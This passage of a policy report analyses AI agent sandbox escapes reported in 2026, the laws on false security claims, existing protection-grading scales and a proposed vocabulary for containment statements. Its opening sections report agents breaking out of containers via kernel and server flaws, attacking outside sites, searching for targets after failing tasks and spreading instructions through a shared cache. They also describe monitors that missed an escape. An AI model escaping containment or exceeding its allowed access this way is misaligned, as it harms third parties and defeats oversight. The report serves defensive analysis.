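Much of the evidence suggests carelessness. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, criticises OpenAI for ignoring what an internal team saw in May and acting only when the agents crashed the server. Green also objects that OpenAI rebuilt the server without fixing a weeks-old flaw in its Linux kernel. On July 19, agents used a published kernel flaw to get from Artifactory's container to the host machine, which a routine update might have prevented.

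Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that in the Irregular incidents the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Nobody had verified that layer before the runs began.

Others think that even a competent operator could not rely on an ordinary sandbox. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) says flatly that a virtual machine won't contain an agent. He quotes a tester who found that GPT-5.6-Cyber succeeded so often against a virtual machine that it "removed all doubt". According to the tester, an off-the-shelf virtual machine has too many features an agent can attack, even a display. The quoted passage gives no success rate or configuration, so the result is hard to compare with other tests. It also doesn't show whether a stripped-down microVM would do better.

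None of the laboratories' incident reports describes an agent defeating a hypervisor. In OpenAI's case, agents broke out of containers and through a package server, which are weaker boundaries. In August, Anthropic also scanned its recent internal evaluations for escapes. It found that models had used various configuration mistakes, but found no case in which a model broke the sandbox itself to reach something outside.

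On July 5 and 6, OpenAI blocked the flaw it had discovered and restricted the requests agents could make to the server. Within about a day of the evaluations resuming, agents got back on the internet through another, previously unknown flaw. This is the best evidence in these incidents that sandboxing has limits, because more diligent patching would not have prevented it. Still, OpenAI could have stopped the evaluations in May or June, and it chose to give skilled hacking agents a complex server with its own route to the internet. Carelessness explains why the problem lasted so long better than it explains the original breach.

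Sandboxes are also limited by the channels that an agent needs to do its work. A network filter can allow or block a site, but it can't easily distinguish an honest contribution to a software project from a malicious one. According to CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, sandboxing determines whether an agent can reach a resource, while a separate control has to determine what it may do there. Green, quoted by Willison (2026), points out that agents in separate sandboxes changed each other's behaviour by leaving instructions in a shared package cache. Green argues that personal agents connected by email or shared documents could spread harmful instructions in the same way, like a computer worm. Strengthening each agent's sandbox would not prevent this, because the instructions would travel through channels that the agents' owners want open.

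An agent can also become a stronger adversary during a run. Many of the agents in these incidents had tasks that they could not complete as intended. ExploitGym's 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that OpenAI's agents discussed in their messages were among those 198. In two of the Irregular incidents, Claude looked for targets on the internet after it failed to reach the fictional one. A developer who plans only for a model that blunders may face a capable model searching for a way out as soon as it cannot complete its task as intended. That is a reason to choose a boundary for the stronger adversary from the start, at least when the model has the skills to escape.

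The laboratories have drawn similar lessons. OpenAI now says that no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust. It plans to use several independent controls and have its own models regularly try to break them. Anthropic asks its testing partners to confirm before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed, to let the model try to escape under close supervision, and to check that the task can be solved. It also wants prompts to tell a model not to use the internet, rather than that it has no internet access. An instruction avoids the problem that arose in Irregular's environments, where Claude was told it had no access and this turned out to be false. AISI holds that good containment should not depend on a model choosing not to test its boundaries.

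All three are also adding monitoring that can stop a run in progress. OpenAI says that its current system, which reads the agents' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic tested several new monitors on its own incidents. Those that can block an action as it happens reliably caught the behaviour, but those that review a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they accepted the model's mistaken conclusion that the internet it was using was a simulation.

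## How the law treats false security claims

California is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, partly because OpenAI had assured the public that its test environments were secure. Regulators in Washington and Brussels are also examining OpenAI and Anthropic. None of this has yet produced a ruling on what a company may say about an AI agent's sandbox. But government lawyers have for years pursued companies that made false security claims about other products, and the same rules would apply to a company that calls its sandbox "isolated".

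### Deception and substantiation

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC (2016), which enforces it, considers a statement or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably under the circumstances and is material, meaning that it would probably affect what they decide or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone, so it would not have needed to settle whether Microsoft worded its Windows NT claims deliberately.

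This test comes from the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception. Under that statement, if reasonable consumers could understand a claim in two ways, the company is liable if either is false. Accurate text further down may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. When a company addresses a specialised audience, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that audience would understand the claim.

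A developer that promises "no path back to the host" on a sales page therefore could not rely on a separate security page to correct that claim. The defence that engineers understand "path" more narrowly would be weak if a significant minority of reasonable engineers did not.

The FTC also requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a claim before they publish it. A company that advertises a sandbox as escape-proof without that basis breaks this rule, even if it tests the sandbox a year later and finds no escape.

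If an advertisement states or implies that a company has a certain level of proof, as the phrase "tests prove" does, the FTC expects the company to have at least that much. Otherwise the FTC weighs factors such as the harm a false claim could cause, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts in the field would consider reasonable. A false claim about containment could lead a customer to lose its passwords and data, which is a reason to expect more evidence than an argument based on the sandbox's design.

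The rule applies only to objective claims, so advertisers don't need evidence for puffery, which ANA (2024), a US advertisers' association, describes as obvious hyperbole and other claims that nobody can measure. ANA warns that a statement can be puffery in one context and an objective claim in another. The arrakis project describes itself as "secure by design", which is close to puffery, although a customer comparing sandboxes might take it more seriously. Daytona's claim to provide "a dedicated kernel" is objective, and anyone with a command line can check it.

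### Zoom, GoDaddy and Illumina

All three of these cases ended in settlements, so the third column contains the government's allegations and not the findings of a court.

| Company | What it told customers | What the government alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom, video calls | Meetings had "end-to-end" encryption with 256-bit keys | Zoom held keys that could unlock most meetings, and its encryption was weaker than advertised | FTC settlement, November 2020, final in 2021: no fine, a required security programme and outside assessments every two years |
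| GoDaddy, website hosting | It used reasonable security to protect customers' websites | It neglected software updates, monitoring and the separation of its shared hosting from less secure systems; attackers got in repeatedly from 2019 to 2022 | FTC settlement, January 2025, final in May: no fine, similar requirements |
| Illumina, gene-sequencing machines | Its software met recognised cybersecurity standards | It sold federal agencies machines with security flaws and had no adequate programme for finding and fixing them | Justice Department settlement, July 2025: $9.8 million |

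Zoom's dispute was largely about a definition. Security engineers use "end-to-end" to mean that only the participants can decrypt a call. Zoom had used it for encryption between a user's device and Zoom's servers, and acknowledged in April 2020 that this differed from the commonly accepted meaning. Zoom said it had never intended to deceive customers, but under the FTC's test a private definition is no defence if reasonable customers understand the term in its ordinary sense. A developer who calls an ordinary container "completely isolated" would have the same problem.

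The FTC's main complaint about Zoom's encryption was that Zoom had misdescribed it. The FTC also accused Zoom of an unfair practice for installing software on Mac computers that bypassed a safeguard in Apple's browser. In GoDaddy's case, the FTC challenged both the company's safeguards and its statements about them. It treated even the general phrase "reasonable security" as a claim that GoDaddy's actual practices could contradict.

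Neither company paid a fine, because the FTC usually can't obtain one for a first deceptive statement. But a company that then violates an FTC order can face civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. Two of the five FTC commissioners voted against the Zoom settlement, partly because it gave Zoom's customers nothing.

The Justice Department pursued Illumina under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that knowingly or recklessly submit false claims for government money. It contended that Illumina's claims were false whether or not anyone had broken into a machine. A company can therefore have to pay for overstating its security even if the weakness it hid has caused no known harm. A former Illumina employee had brought the case and received $1.9 million of the settlement. Such awards give engineers a strong reason to report security statements they know are false.

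### General praise and specific promises

SolarWinds makes software for managing computer networks. In 2020, it disclosed that hackers, whom the US government later linked to Russian intelligence, had hidden malicious code in its updates. Up to 18,000 customers installed them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects investors, sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. It accused them of misleading investors about the company's security before and after the attack.

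In July 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds. The company had praised its security in press releases, blog posts and podcasts, saying for example that it placed a premium on the security of its products. Engelmayer held that these statements were puffery, too general for a reasonable investor to rely on.

The judge let the SEC continue with its fraud claims about a "Security Statement" on SolarWinds' website. In it, SolarWinds said that it enforced strong passwords and gave employees only the access they needed. The SEC alleged that many employees had administrator rights for years and that one server's password was "solarwinds123". SolarWinds had written the page mainly for customers, but investors could read it too.

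Engelmayer was deciding whether the case could proceed, so he assumed that the SEC's allegations were true. Nobody tested them at trial. On November 20, 2025, the SEC permanently dropped the rest of the case, describing this as an exercise of its discretion that did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. The 2024 decision is a useful guide to where a judge may draw the line, but it doesn't bind other judges. It also concerns investors, and a customer choosing a sandbox may reasonably rely on a sentence that an investor would ignore.

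### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed suit on November 16, 2026. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges both misleading statements and inadequate safeguards. It makes every factual allegation "based on information and belief", which means the state has yet to prove any of them.

California alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured users and the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes strong enough to stop them from breaking out. It also alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and ignored or missed signs that agents had got out. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) describes an allegation that connects OpenAI's public statements to its safeguards,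 namely that it failed to carry out the continuous monitoring called for in its own published safety policy, the Preparedness Framework.

California relies on two laws in its suit against OpenAI. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) explains that the Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, while the public-nuisance provisions concern interference with rights a community shares. The nuisance claim doesn't depend on what OpenAI said, so California could lose its claim about misleading statements and still win an order requiring OpenAI to test its models more safely.

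OpenAI has acknowledged that agents reached the internet weeks before the attack, which supports much of the allegation about safeguards. The allegation about OpenAI's statements may be harder to prove. California will need to identify what OpenAI said and when, and show that the statements were likely to deceive the public. OpenAI's heading about a "secure environment" appeared after the attack, so it can't have misled anyone beforehand. OpenAI could also argue that people who pay for ChatGPT don't choose it for the security of internal tests. California could answer that the tests endangered those customers along with everyone else on the internet.

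At least one detail in the complaint conflicts with OpenAI's account. California writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to OpenAI's timeline, OpenAI identified its own agents as the attackers and told Hugging Face.

Xinhua reports an allegation that OpenAI admitted more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. If both figures count the same kind of event, OpenAI left about two-thirds of the cases out of the public record. But it may have published only its more serious incidents, which a company can reasonably do. California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information"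 and similar material.

According to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that it has made an extensive and transparent effort to address the problem, and that the suit singles it out for something every major AI lab has identified. The second point is some defence against the charge that OpenAI's safeguards were unusually poor, but not against the charge that it described them inaccurately.

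California wants court orders, restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The total penalty would depend on what the court counted as a violation. It would be $400,000 if the court counted 80 incidents, or $5 billion if it counted a million misled customers.

Fifteen states have also demanded transparency and accountability from OpenAI after the breach, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The announcement wrongly describes the experimental model as "released", when OpenAI was still testing it internally. Florida's suit has little to do with containment. The Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* lists counts of deception,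 negligence and nuisance that concern ChatGPT's effects on its users.

### Investigations in Washington and Brussels

The FTC has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, as CBS News reported in October 2026. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

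The FTC is investigating under its power over both unfair and deceptive practices, so it could examine safeguards, statements or both. To show that weak safeguards are unfair, it would have to prove that they caused or were likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits did not outweigh it. A subpoena is a demand for evidence, and the FTC has not publicly accused either company of breaking the law.

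The European Commission's plans are at an even earlier stage. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission intends to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month. The Commission had reportedly already asked how both companies contain and test their models, which suggests it is mainly concerned with safeguards. But the EU's AI Act also lets the Commission fine a company for answering a formal request with incorrect or misleading information.

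Some lawyers argue that the 2026 incidents fall outside the Commission's authority because the Act exempts research and testing before release. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission might argue that agents loose on the internet were being tested in such conditions, and the companies would probably reply that they never intended such a test.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

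The cases so far have punished companies for false statements but rarely required them to make true ones. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) will require more true statements. It covers software and connected devices that companies supply commercially in the EU, which would include a coding agent that runs on the user's computer. It mostly excludes separate cloud services.

From December 11, 2027, manufacturers must give users certain information about a product's security, including:

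- the product's intended purpose, its security properties and the security environment the manufacturer provides
- any known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that could create significant cybersecurity risks
- how to use the product securely, and how changes to it may affect the security of data
- how to install security updates, and the date on which support ends

For an agent tool, the second item would plausibly include a mode that skips permission prompts or a default list of domains broad enough to let data leak. An abandoned product such as arrakis would need a published end date for support if its developer supplied it commercially.

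Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to send authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. They must also inform affected users. Products that reach the market before the 2027 deadline are exempt from most of the other requirements unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them later. Fines for breaching the main duties can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

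The Act treats hypervisors and container runtimes as "important" products and requires them to have either an outside assessment or a suitable European certificate. But a larger product doesn't count as important merely because it contains one of these, so the maker of a coding agent with a built-in sandbox may be able to assess its own product.

Manufacturers must also keep test reports in their technical documentation, but they have to provide that documentation only to the authorities, not to users. A developer could therefore comply fully without telling customers who had attacked the sandbox in tests or for how long.

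### Whether liability makes companies say less

The SolarWinds decision could easily encourage vague security claims. SolarWinds faced years of litigation over a page of specific claims, while its general praise of its own security caused it no legal trouble. A cautious lawyer might advise a developer to replace its list of sandbox mechanisms with "enterprise-grade security", and customers would lose the statements they can most easily check. Security executives and business groups also warned the court that the SEC's case would discourage staff from discussing weaknesses frankly, because much of it relied on internal messages.

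The concern is greatest for incident reports. Much of what the public knows about the 2026 incidents comes from disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, which regulators are now using to investigate the two companies. If a smaller company's agent briefly reached an outsider's server and nobody outside the company noticed, the company might decide it was safer to say nothing.

For product descriptions, the argument for vagueness is weaker. GoDaddy's broad assurances didn't protect it from the FTC, which also considers implied claims and misleading omissions. Broad claims are also harder to support. A developer can test a narrow claim, such as "shell commands can write only in the working folder", before each release. The SEC objected to SolarWinds' specific statements because it believed they were false. A dated statement that the company had checked against its practice would have been much easier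 to defend.

Saying nothing is also legally risky, at least in California, where the state's case against OpenAI rests partly on incidents the company allegedly did not disclose.

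## Existing scales for grading protection

A developer could use a grade to make a specific claim without a page of conditions. Common Criteria's Evaluation Assurance Levels (EALs) grade the evaluators' work, so a buyer can learn little from an EAL alone about how well a sandbox contains an agent. Other scales grade how a protection is arranged, how long it resists certain tools, which attacker it should stop, what records come with it, or how willing its maker is to repair it.

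### Tools, host and network

The nearest thing to a scale for agent sandboxes comes from the UK AI Security Institute. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, published in August 2025, is for people who test AI agents with Inspect, the institute's open-source evaluation framework. Its protocol classifies isolation on three axes:

- Tooling: which tools the model may use, and whether it may execute code
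- Host: how the sandbox stops the model from escaping to the host or compromising it
- Network: how far the model can interact with outside systems, including the internet

The notation gives each axis a letter and a number, so T0.H2.N2 means level 0 for tooling and level 2 for both host and network. Andronchik and Lokhmakov apply this rating to organisations that run whatever code an agent writes, so a tooling level of 0 presumably means no restriction.

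Rating each boundary separately lets readers see a weak one even when another is strong. For the AISI tests that went wrong in July 2026, a three-part rating would have shown that the network was open although the host boundary was strong. The word "sandboxed" did not distinguish between the two.

The code describes how a sandbox is arranged but not how thoroughly it has been tested. Two sandboxes could have the same host rating even if experts had spent a month attacking one and nobody had tested the other. This omission matters less to AISI, which designed the protocol to help senior staff and technical leads decide case by case how to run an evaluation. They can ask their own engineers what has been tested, whereas a customer reading a product page has no such access.

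The code can also change meaning when other people borrow it. Andronchik and Lokhmakov use T0.H2.N2 as the name of a threat model in which an operator distrusts the software but trusts the machines, although none of the three axes rates trust. The five products they compare under this label belong to three classes of isolation, so "H2" can't show how strong each product's boundary is. They may have meant the protection that such an operator needs rather than the protection a product provides.

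### Tools and minutes

Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a US testing company, rates burglary-resistant safes by attacking them. A TL-15 safe has withstood 15 minutes of work with hand tools, drills, portable electric tools and devices that apply pressure. A TL-30 safe has withstood 30 minutes of work with the same tools plus abrasive cutting wheels and power saws. The safe fails if the testers open the door or make a hole of six square inches through it. UL counts only the time the testers spend working on the safe.

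Both ratings cover only the door and front face. A safe that has passed on all six sides is rated TL-30x6. A TL-15 safe must also weigh at least 750 pounds or come with anchors, because a burglar who can carry it away has unlimited time to open it.

A UL rating gives the owner a number to compare with the time that guards or police need to arrive, but doesn't guarantee that a burglar will fail. Similarly, a sandbox that only delays an agent is useful only if someone can step in before the agent gets out. OpenAI's rebuilt package server held the company's agents for about a day, but the delay didn't help because OpenAI took another 11 days to step in.

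For AI agents, tokens are a better measure of working time than hours, because an attacker can run many copies of an agent at once. A sandbox developer could report that a named model, with a stated set of tools, failed to escape in ten runs of 100 million tokens each.

Naming the tools also lets a buyer see what the rating excludes. Neither TL rating covers cutting torches, for which UL has a separate class. An old safe keeps its rating when better tools go on sale, but its owner can see which tools the testers used and judge whether the rating is out of date. The owner couldn't do that if the label said only "burglar-proof."

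### Named attackers

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, defines five security levels by the kind of attack that each should probably stop. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who steals them can run the model.

| Level | Attack it should probably stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One hobbyist, several days, up to $1,000 |
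| SL2 | Opportunistic attempts by professionals | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, such as state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

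A manager with no security training can understand this table and decide which row to worry about. The phrase "protected against skilled attackers" could refer to any level from SL2 to SL5, across which attackers' budgets vary by a factor of 100,000.

RAND defines each level and recommends measures for reaching it, but there is little evidence that the measures suffice, because nobody can stage a billion-dollar attack to test them. A company that adopts the SL3 measures can reasonably say that it designed its security for SL3, but calling itself "SL3 secure" would wrongly suggest that its security had passed a test.

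A developer also can't apply RAND's levels directly to a sandbox. RAND was mostly concerned with people trying to get in and take something, whereas a sandboxed agent starts inside with a command line and perhaps some credentials.

AI also changes what an attacker can do with a given budget. Many SandboxEscapeBench runs cost about a dollar, so the SL1 hobbyist could now pay for roughly 1,000 attempts by a model with far more knowledge of container flaws. A claim that names an attacker should therefore mention the AI systems the attacker is assumed to have.

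### A grade with a record attached

SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, grades how well a software package is protected against tampering on its way from the source code to the customer. Google introduced it in 2021, and an open-source security foundation now maintains it. Its main levels concern the build, the step that turns source code into a finished package:

- Level 1: the developer supplies provenance, a record of what built the package, from which source and by what process.
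- Level 2: a hosted build service creates the record and signs it.
- Level 3: the service also prevents builds from influencing one another and keeps the signing key away from the steps that a developer can program.

A customer can verify the signature and check that the record contains the digital fingerprint of the package they received. The record for one version doesn't match the next version, so a seller can't apply the grade to a later product, as people did with the C2 rating of Windows NT.

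The check can't fully verify level 3. The record identifies the build service, but it can't prove that the service isolates its builds. The customer has to decide beforehand how far to trust the service, and so has to accept the containment claim on other evidence. A checkable record is still much better than a grade alone, as long as the reader knows which part of the grade it supports.

SLSA's first version had four levels, each with requirements for source code, builds, provenance and general security. A team had to meet all of a level's requirements to reach it, so one with an excellent build service got no credit for it until its handling of source code also met the requirements. Version 1.0, released in 2023, split the levels into separate tracks, but it included only the build track and postponed the old level 4. A track for source code followed later.

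Singh and colleagues propose 15 dimensions for judging the evidence from a sandbox, and a rule that caps the strength of any claim about deployment at the weakest dimension the claim depends on. SLSA's first version also let the weakest area decide, but it counted every area, not just those relevant to a particular claim. Suppose the evidence is strong for an agent's host boundary and weak for its network filter. The claim that the agent can't take over the host keeps its strong support, provided that it doesn't depend on the filter, but the claim that the customer's data can't leave gets only weak support, because the network is one way out. So the ratings can stay separate, and the minimum applies when someone combines them into a particular claim.

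### What Microsoft promises to patch

Microsoft's servicing criteria for Windows list the features that the company treats as security boundaries and the goal of each, without measuring their strength. When someone reports a flaw, Microsoft asks whether it violates the goal of a boundary or security feature and whether it is severe enough. If so, Microsoft intends to fix it in the supported versions. Otherwise, by default, the company leaves it for a future version of Windows. Microsoft (2018) published the criteria partly so that researchers would know in advance which reports would lead to a fix.

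| Feature | Security boundary? | Microsoft's description |
|---|---|---|
| Hyper-V virtual machine | Yes | One virtual machine can't access or tamper with another's code and data |
| Hyper-V isolated container | Yes | The same, because each container runs in a small virtual machine |
| AppContainer, a sandbox for single applications | Yes | The application can't reach anything outside its granted capabilities |
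| Windows Server container | No | It shares the kernel and isn't meant for hostile customers on one machine |
| Administrator to kernel | No | Administrators control the machine's security and can switch it off |

An AppContainer is a security boundary but a Windows Server container isn't, so the word "container" is not a reliable guide to how strong the isolation is. Microsoft's *Container security* doesn't count ordinary Linux containers as a boundary either, and it recommends hypervisor isolation wherever potentially hostile customers share a machine.

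The classification also determines what counts as a security flaw. If a program with administrator rights breaks out of a Windows Server container, Microsoft treats the flaw as an ordinary bug and fixes it through its normal process. This case is realistic for anyone who gives an agent its own container, since most of the agents in SandboxEscapeBench had full rights inside their Linux containers.

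By default, anything Microsoft doesn't list as a boundary is not one. This rule helps compare agent products on Windows. Gemini CLI's Windows sandbox relies on integrity levels, which Microsoft doesn't list. OpenAI's design for Codex uses a dedicated user account, and Microsoft does list the separation between users. That doesn't make Codex's sandbox itself a Microsoft boundary, but part of the sandbox relies on a boundary that Microsoft has committed to repair.

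A third group of features, which Microsoft calls defence in depth, makes attacks harder but can't reliably stop them, and Microsoft doesn't patch bypasses of them by default. The group includes the prompts that ask for an administrator's consent and a feature that protects chosen folders from malicious programs. It also includes Shielded Virtual Machines, which are meant to protect a virtual machine from a malicious administrator. They depend on keeping administrators out of the kernel. Microsoft doesn't defend that separation, so it won't promise to defend a feature that depends on it. Singh and colleagues' rule would give the same result.

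Microsoft sets no deadline for the fixes it promises, limits them to those that are "commercially reasonable" and reserves the right to make exceptions. Listing a boundary commits the company to calling a breach a flaw, which makes it much harder to say afterwards that the feature was never meant to stop the attack. The listing isn't evidence that the boundary is hard to break. Docker could make a similar commitment by listing the ways its microVMs are allowed to affect the host and promising to treat any other route as a vulnerability.

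### A protection that was not yet a boundary

Google declined to call the V8 Sandbox a "boundary" although it was already running in Chrome. V8 is the part of Chrome that runs the JavaScript in web pages, and its flaws often let a malicious page corrupt memory. The sandbox is meant to confine that corruption to one region so that it can't spread to the rest of the process.

In April 2024, V8's developers announced that they no longer considered the V8 sandbox experimental. It had been on by default in Chrome for about two years. They called the current release "a sort of 'beta'" and wrote that they still had to resolve a number of issues before the sandbox became a strong security boundary. That November, Google widened the rewards for defeating it, but the *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* still described it as not yet a full boundary. According to Chromium's *Quarterly Updates*,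 the V8 team was working through known issues at the end of 2025, and the updates for the first half of 2026 announce no change in the sandbox's status.

The caution was justified. *Empirical Security Analysis of Software-based Fault Isolation through Controlled Fault Injection* (2025) simulated an attacker with full control of the memory inside V8's sandbox and found 19 bugs that would let the attacker bypass it. The paper considers the designs of sandboxes of this type surprisingly little tested.

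Google made such tests easier by stating what the sandbox should withstand. The V8 readme assumes that an attacker can change anything inside the sandbox at any time and can also read memory outside it. The sandbox is meant only to prevent harmful writes to memory outside it, so a company can't rely on it to hide secrets kept elsewhere in the same process, although many people would expect that of a sandbox. Developers can switch on a test mode that gives them the assumed attacker's powers and reports when the sandbox has failed.

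The rewards also reflect the V8 Sandbox's lower status. Under the 2024 rules, Google offered up to $20,000 for getting past it and up to $250,000 for escaping the older sandbox around the whole process. The gap exaggerates the difference in strength, because researchers attacking the V8 Sandbox could start with control of the memory inside it. Still, the rules show that Chrome has two sandboxes and that Google vouched for only the older one as a full boundary.

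Few developers of agent tools say that a protection is unfinished when they ship it. "On by default, not yet a security boundary" would be an accurate label for several of their sandboxes. It would also protect the developer, since customers would have been told not to rely on the feature alone.

### "Validated" and "compliant"

FIPS 140 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the components that encrypt data and manage keys. "FIPS validated" means that an accredited laboratory has tested a particular version of a module and that the US and Canadian governments have issued a numbered certificate for it. Anyone can look up the number to see which version the laboratory tested and on which systems.

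"FIPS compliant" has no such meaning. A seller may use it for a product that contains someone else's validated module, for one that merely uses an approved encryption method, or for one that the seller believes would pass. All of these statements can be true. But US agencies that must encrypt sensitive data need a validated module, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs the scheme on the US side, regards data encrypted without one as unprotected. The customer who takes "compliant" for "validated" may therefore have bought something they can't use, from a seller who never wrote a false word. (That would not necessarily protect the seller under the FTC's test for deception.)

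Sellers can make the same substitution with sandbox terms. "Runs in a microVM" names a mechanism that a customer can check, while "VM-grade isolation" could describe almost anything. Defining a word strictly won't prevent this, because sellers can still use a similar word. The certificate number is harder to imitate. If a grade always appears with a reference to a dated report, as the grades proposed in the next section do, a missing reference is obvious.

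Even genuine validation goes out of date. A certificate normally lasts five years, and when a developer fixes a flaw in the module, customers may temporarily have to choose between the validated version and the fixed one.

### The scales compared

The entries for evidence refer to what someone must produce before using the grade, which for three of the scales is nothing at all.

| Scale | What is graded | Adversary named | Evidence required | Expiry |
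|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's sandboxing levels | Limits on tools, host access and network | None in the code | None | None in the code |
| UL's TL-15 and TL-30 | A safe's door and front face | A burglar with listed tools and 15 or 30 minutes | An attack by UL's testers | None for a safe already labelled |
| RAND's SL1 to SL5 | Protection of model weights against theft | Five, by skill, staff, time and money | No set test; a judgement that the measures suffice | None |
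| SLSA's build levels | Protection of a package's build | Someone tampering after the build (level 2) or during it (level 3) | A provenance record, signed from level 2 | Each record covers one package |
| Microsoft's servicing criteria | Whether Microsoft intends to fix a breach | Partly, such as a program without administrator rights | None about strength | When support for the Windows version ends |
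| V8 Sandbox status | How ready one protection is | An attacker who controls all memory inside the sandbox | No published threshold for "full boundary" | When the developers change the status |
| "FIPS validated" | One version of a cryptographic module | None | Laboratory tests and a government certificate | Normally five years |
| "FIPS compliant" | Whatever the seller means | None | None | None |

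## A proposed vocabulary for stating containment strength

Whiteley (2026), in *The AI escape is a red herring*, argues that the real problem with AI sandboxes is that people can't tell a good one from a bad one. The proposal below is meant to help them do so with a containment statement, which sets out what a claim covers, and an evidence grade, one word for how much support the claim has. It borrows from older schemes, but nobody has yet tried it on a real product.

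*U of T and Vector researchers create AI agent containment guidelines* (Kervin, 2026) describes new Canadian federal recommendations on restricting what agents can access and limiting the damage if something goes wrong. The recommendations cover how to build containment, but buyers and managers also need a way to describe containment that has already been built.

### The containment statement

A full statement has seven parts.

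| Part | What to write | What people often leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary and version | The component that enforces the limit, its version and the settings that matter | The version of the hypervisor inside a product |
| Coverage | Which of the agent's tools and processes run inside the sandbox, and which run outside | MCP servers, hooks and approved exceptions |
| Permitted channels | Every folder, address, credential and shared service the agent can use | A server that can itself reach the internet |
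| Adversary | Who or what the boundary should hold, with what skill, time, tools and AI model | Whether the agent is trying to get out |
| Property | What the boundary protects, and against what | Whether the claim is about the host, the data or outsiders |
| Evidence | The grade, and a reference to the document behind it | The number of attempts |
| Date and voiding conditions | When somebody last confirmed the claim, and what would end it | Software updates |

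Each statement should cover one property. A developer needs two statements to claim both that an agent can't take over the host and that a customer's data can't leave, because the claims depend on different components.

A developer who can't fill in one of the parts should write "unknown" so that a buyer can ask about it. If the part is left out, the buyer may never notice. Andronchik and Lokhmakov follow a similar rule in their comparison of five products, where an inconclusive result counts as neither a pass nor a fail.

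The containment statement resembles the form for claims that Singh and colleagues propose. Their form covers an experiment and how far its results carry over to real use. A containment statement describes a product that people are already using, so it also needs to list the permitted channels and the conditions under which the claim would no longer hold.

### Four grades and a separate mark

The grades record what people have done to find out whether a claim is true. They are cumulative, so a claim graded "tested" must also qualify as "checked".

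| Grade | What has happened | Document behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | Somebody designed or configured the sandbox to have the property | Documentation or a settings file, with its version |
| Checked | Somebody inspected the running deployment and tried the forbidden actions from inside | A dated record of the commands, their output, the version and the settings |
| Tested | Somebody tried stated attacks and counted the results | A test report giving the model, budget, attempts, configuration and date |
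| Attacked | Outsiders chose their own methods, within a stated budget and with a stated model, and published their findings | The outsiders' public report |

A claim keeps its grade only as long as no known attack would let the stated adversary defeat it. None of the grades means that a sandbox is unbreakable.

An alternative is to define "sandbox" more strictly. *The Sandboxing Manifesto*, by NOFire, a company whose agents investigate failures in customers' systems, calls a sandbox "a falsifiable claim" and reserves the word for microVMs whose isolation no configuration can weaken, which rules out containers and gVisor. Treating the word as a claim that can be disproved is a good idea, but NOFire's definition is mostly about the mechanism, and a buyer would still have to ask who had checked it. Configuration can also weaken a sandbox with a hypervisor, as the shared folder in Edera's benchmark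 showed.

Most of the developers' documentation compared earlier supports only the term "intended". A settings file also supports only that term, because the software may not apply the settings. Convective's *Is Your AI Agent Sandbox Enforced?* cites a tool that GitHub released in September 2026 to validate the settings companies use to manage its Copilot agent. GitHub explained that malformed or unsupported settings "can prevent policies from being enforced", so a typing error could leave an administrator's policy without effect.

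A limit counts as "checked" only if somebody has tried the forbidden action in the deployment that will actually run. If commands shouldn't reach the internet, the tester uses a command to try to connect to it. The tester should also try something the policy allows, because a broken network connection would otherwise look like a working limit.

A check can still be wrong. When Andronchik and Lokhmakov inspected arrakis, they found no system-call filter on its hypervisor's main thread, but the other 32 threads had one. Anyone who inspected only the main thread would have classed arrakis with the products that had no filter. The record should therefore include what the checker examined as well as the verdict.

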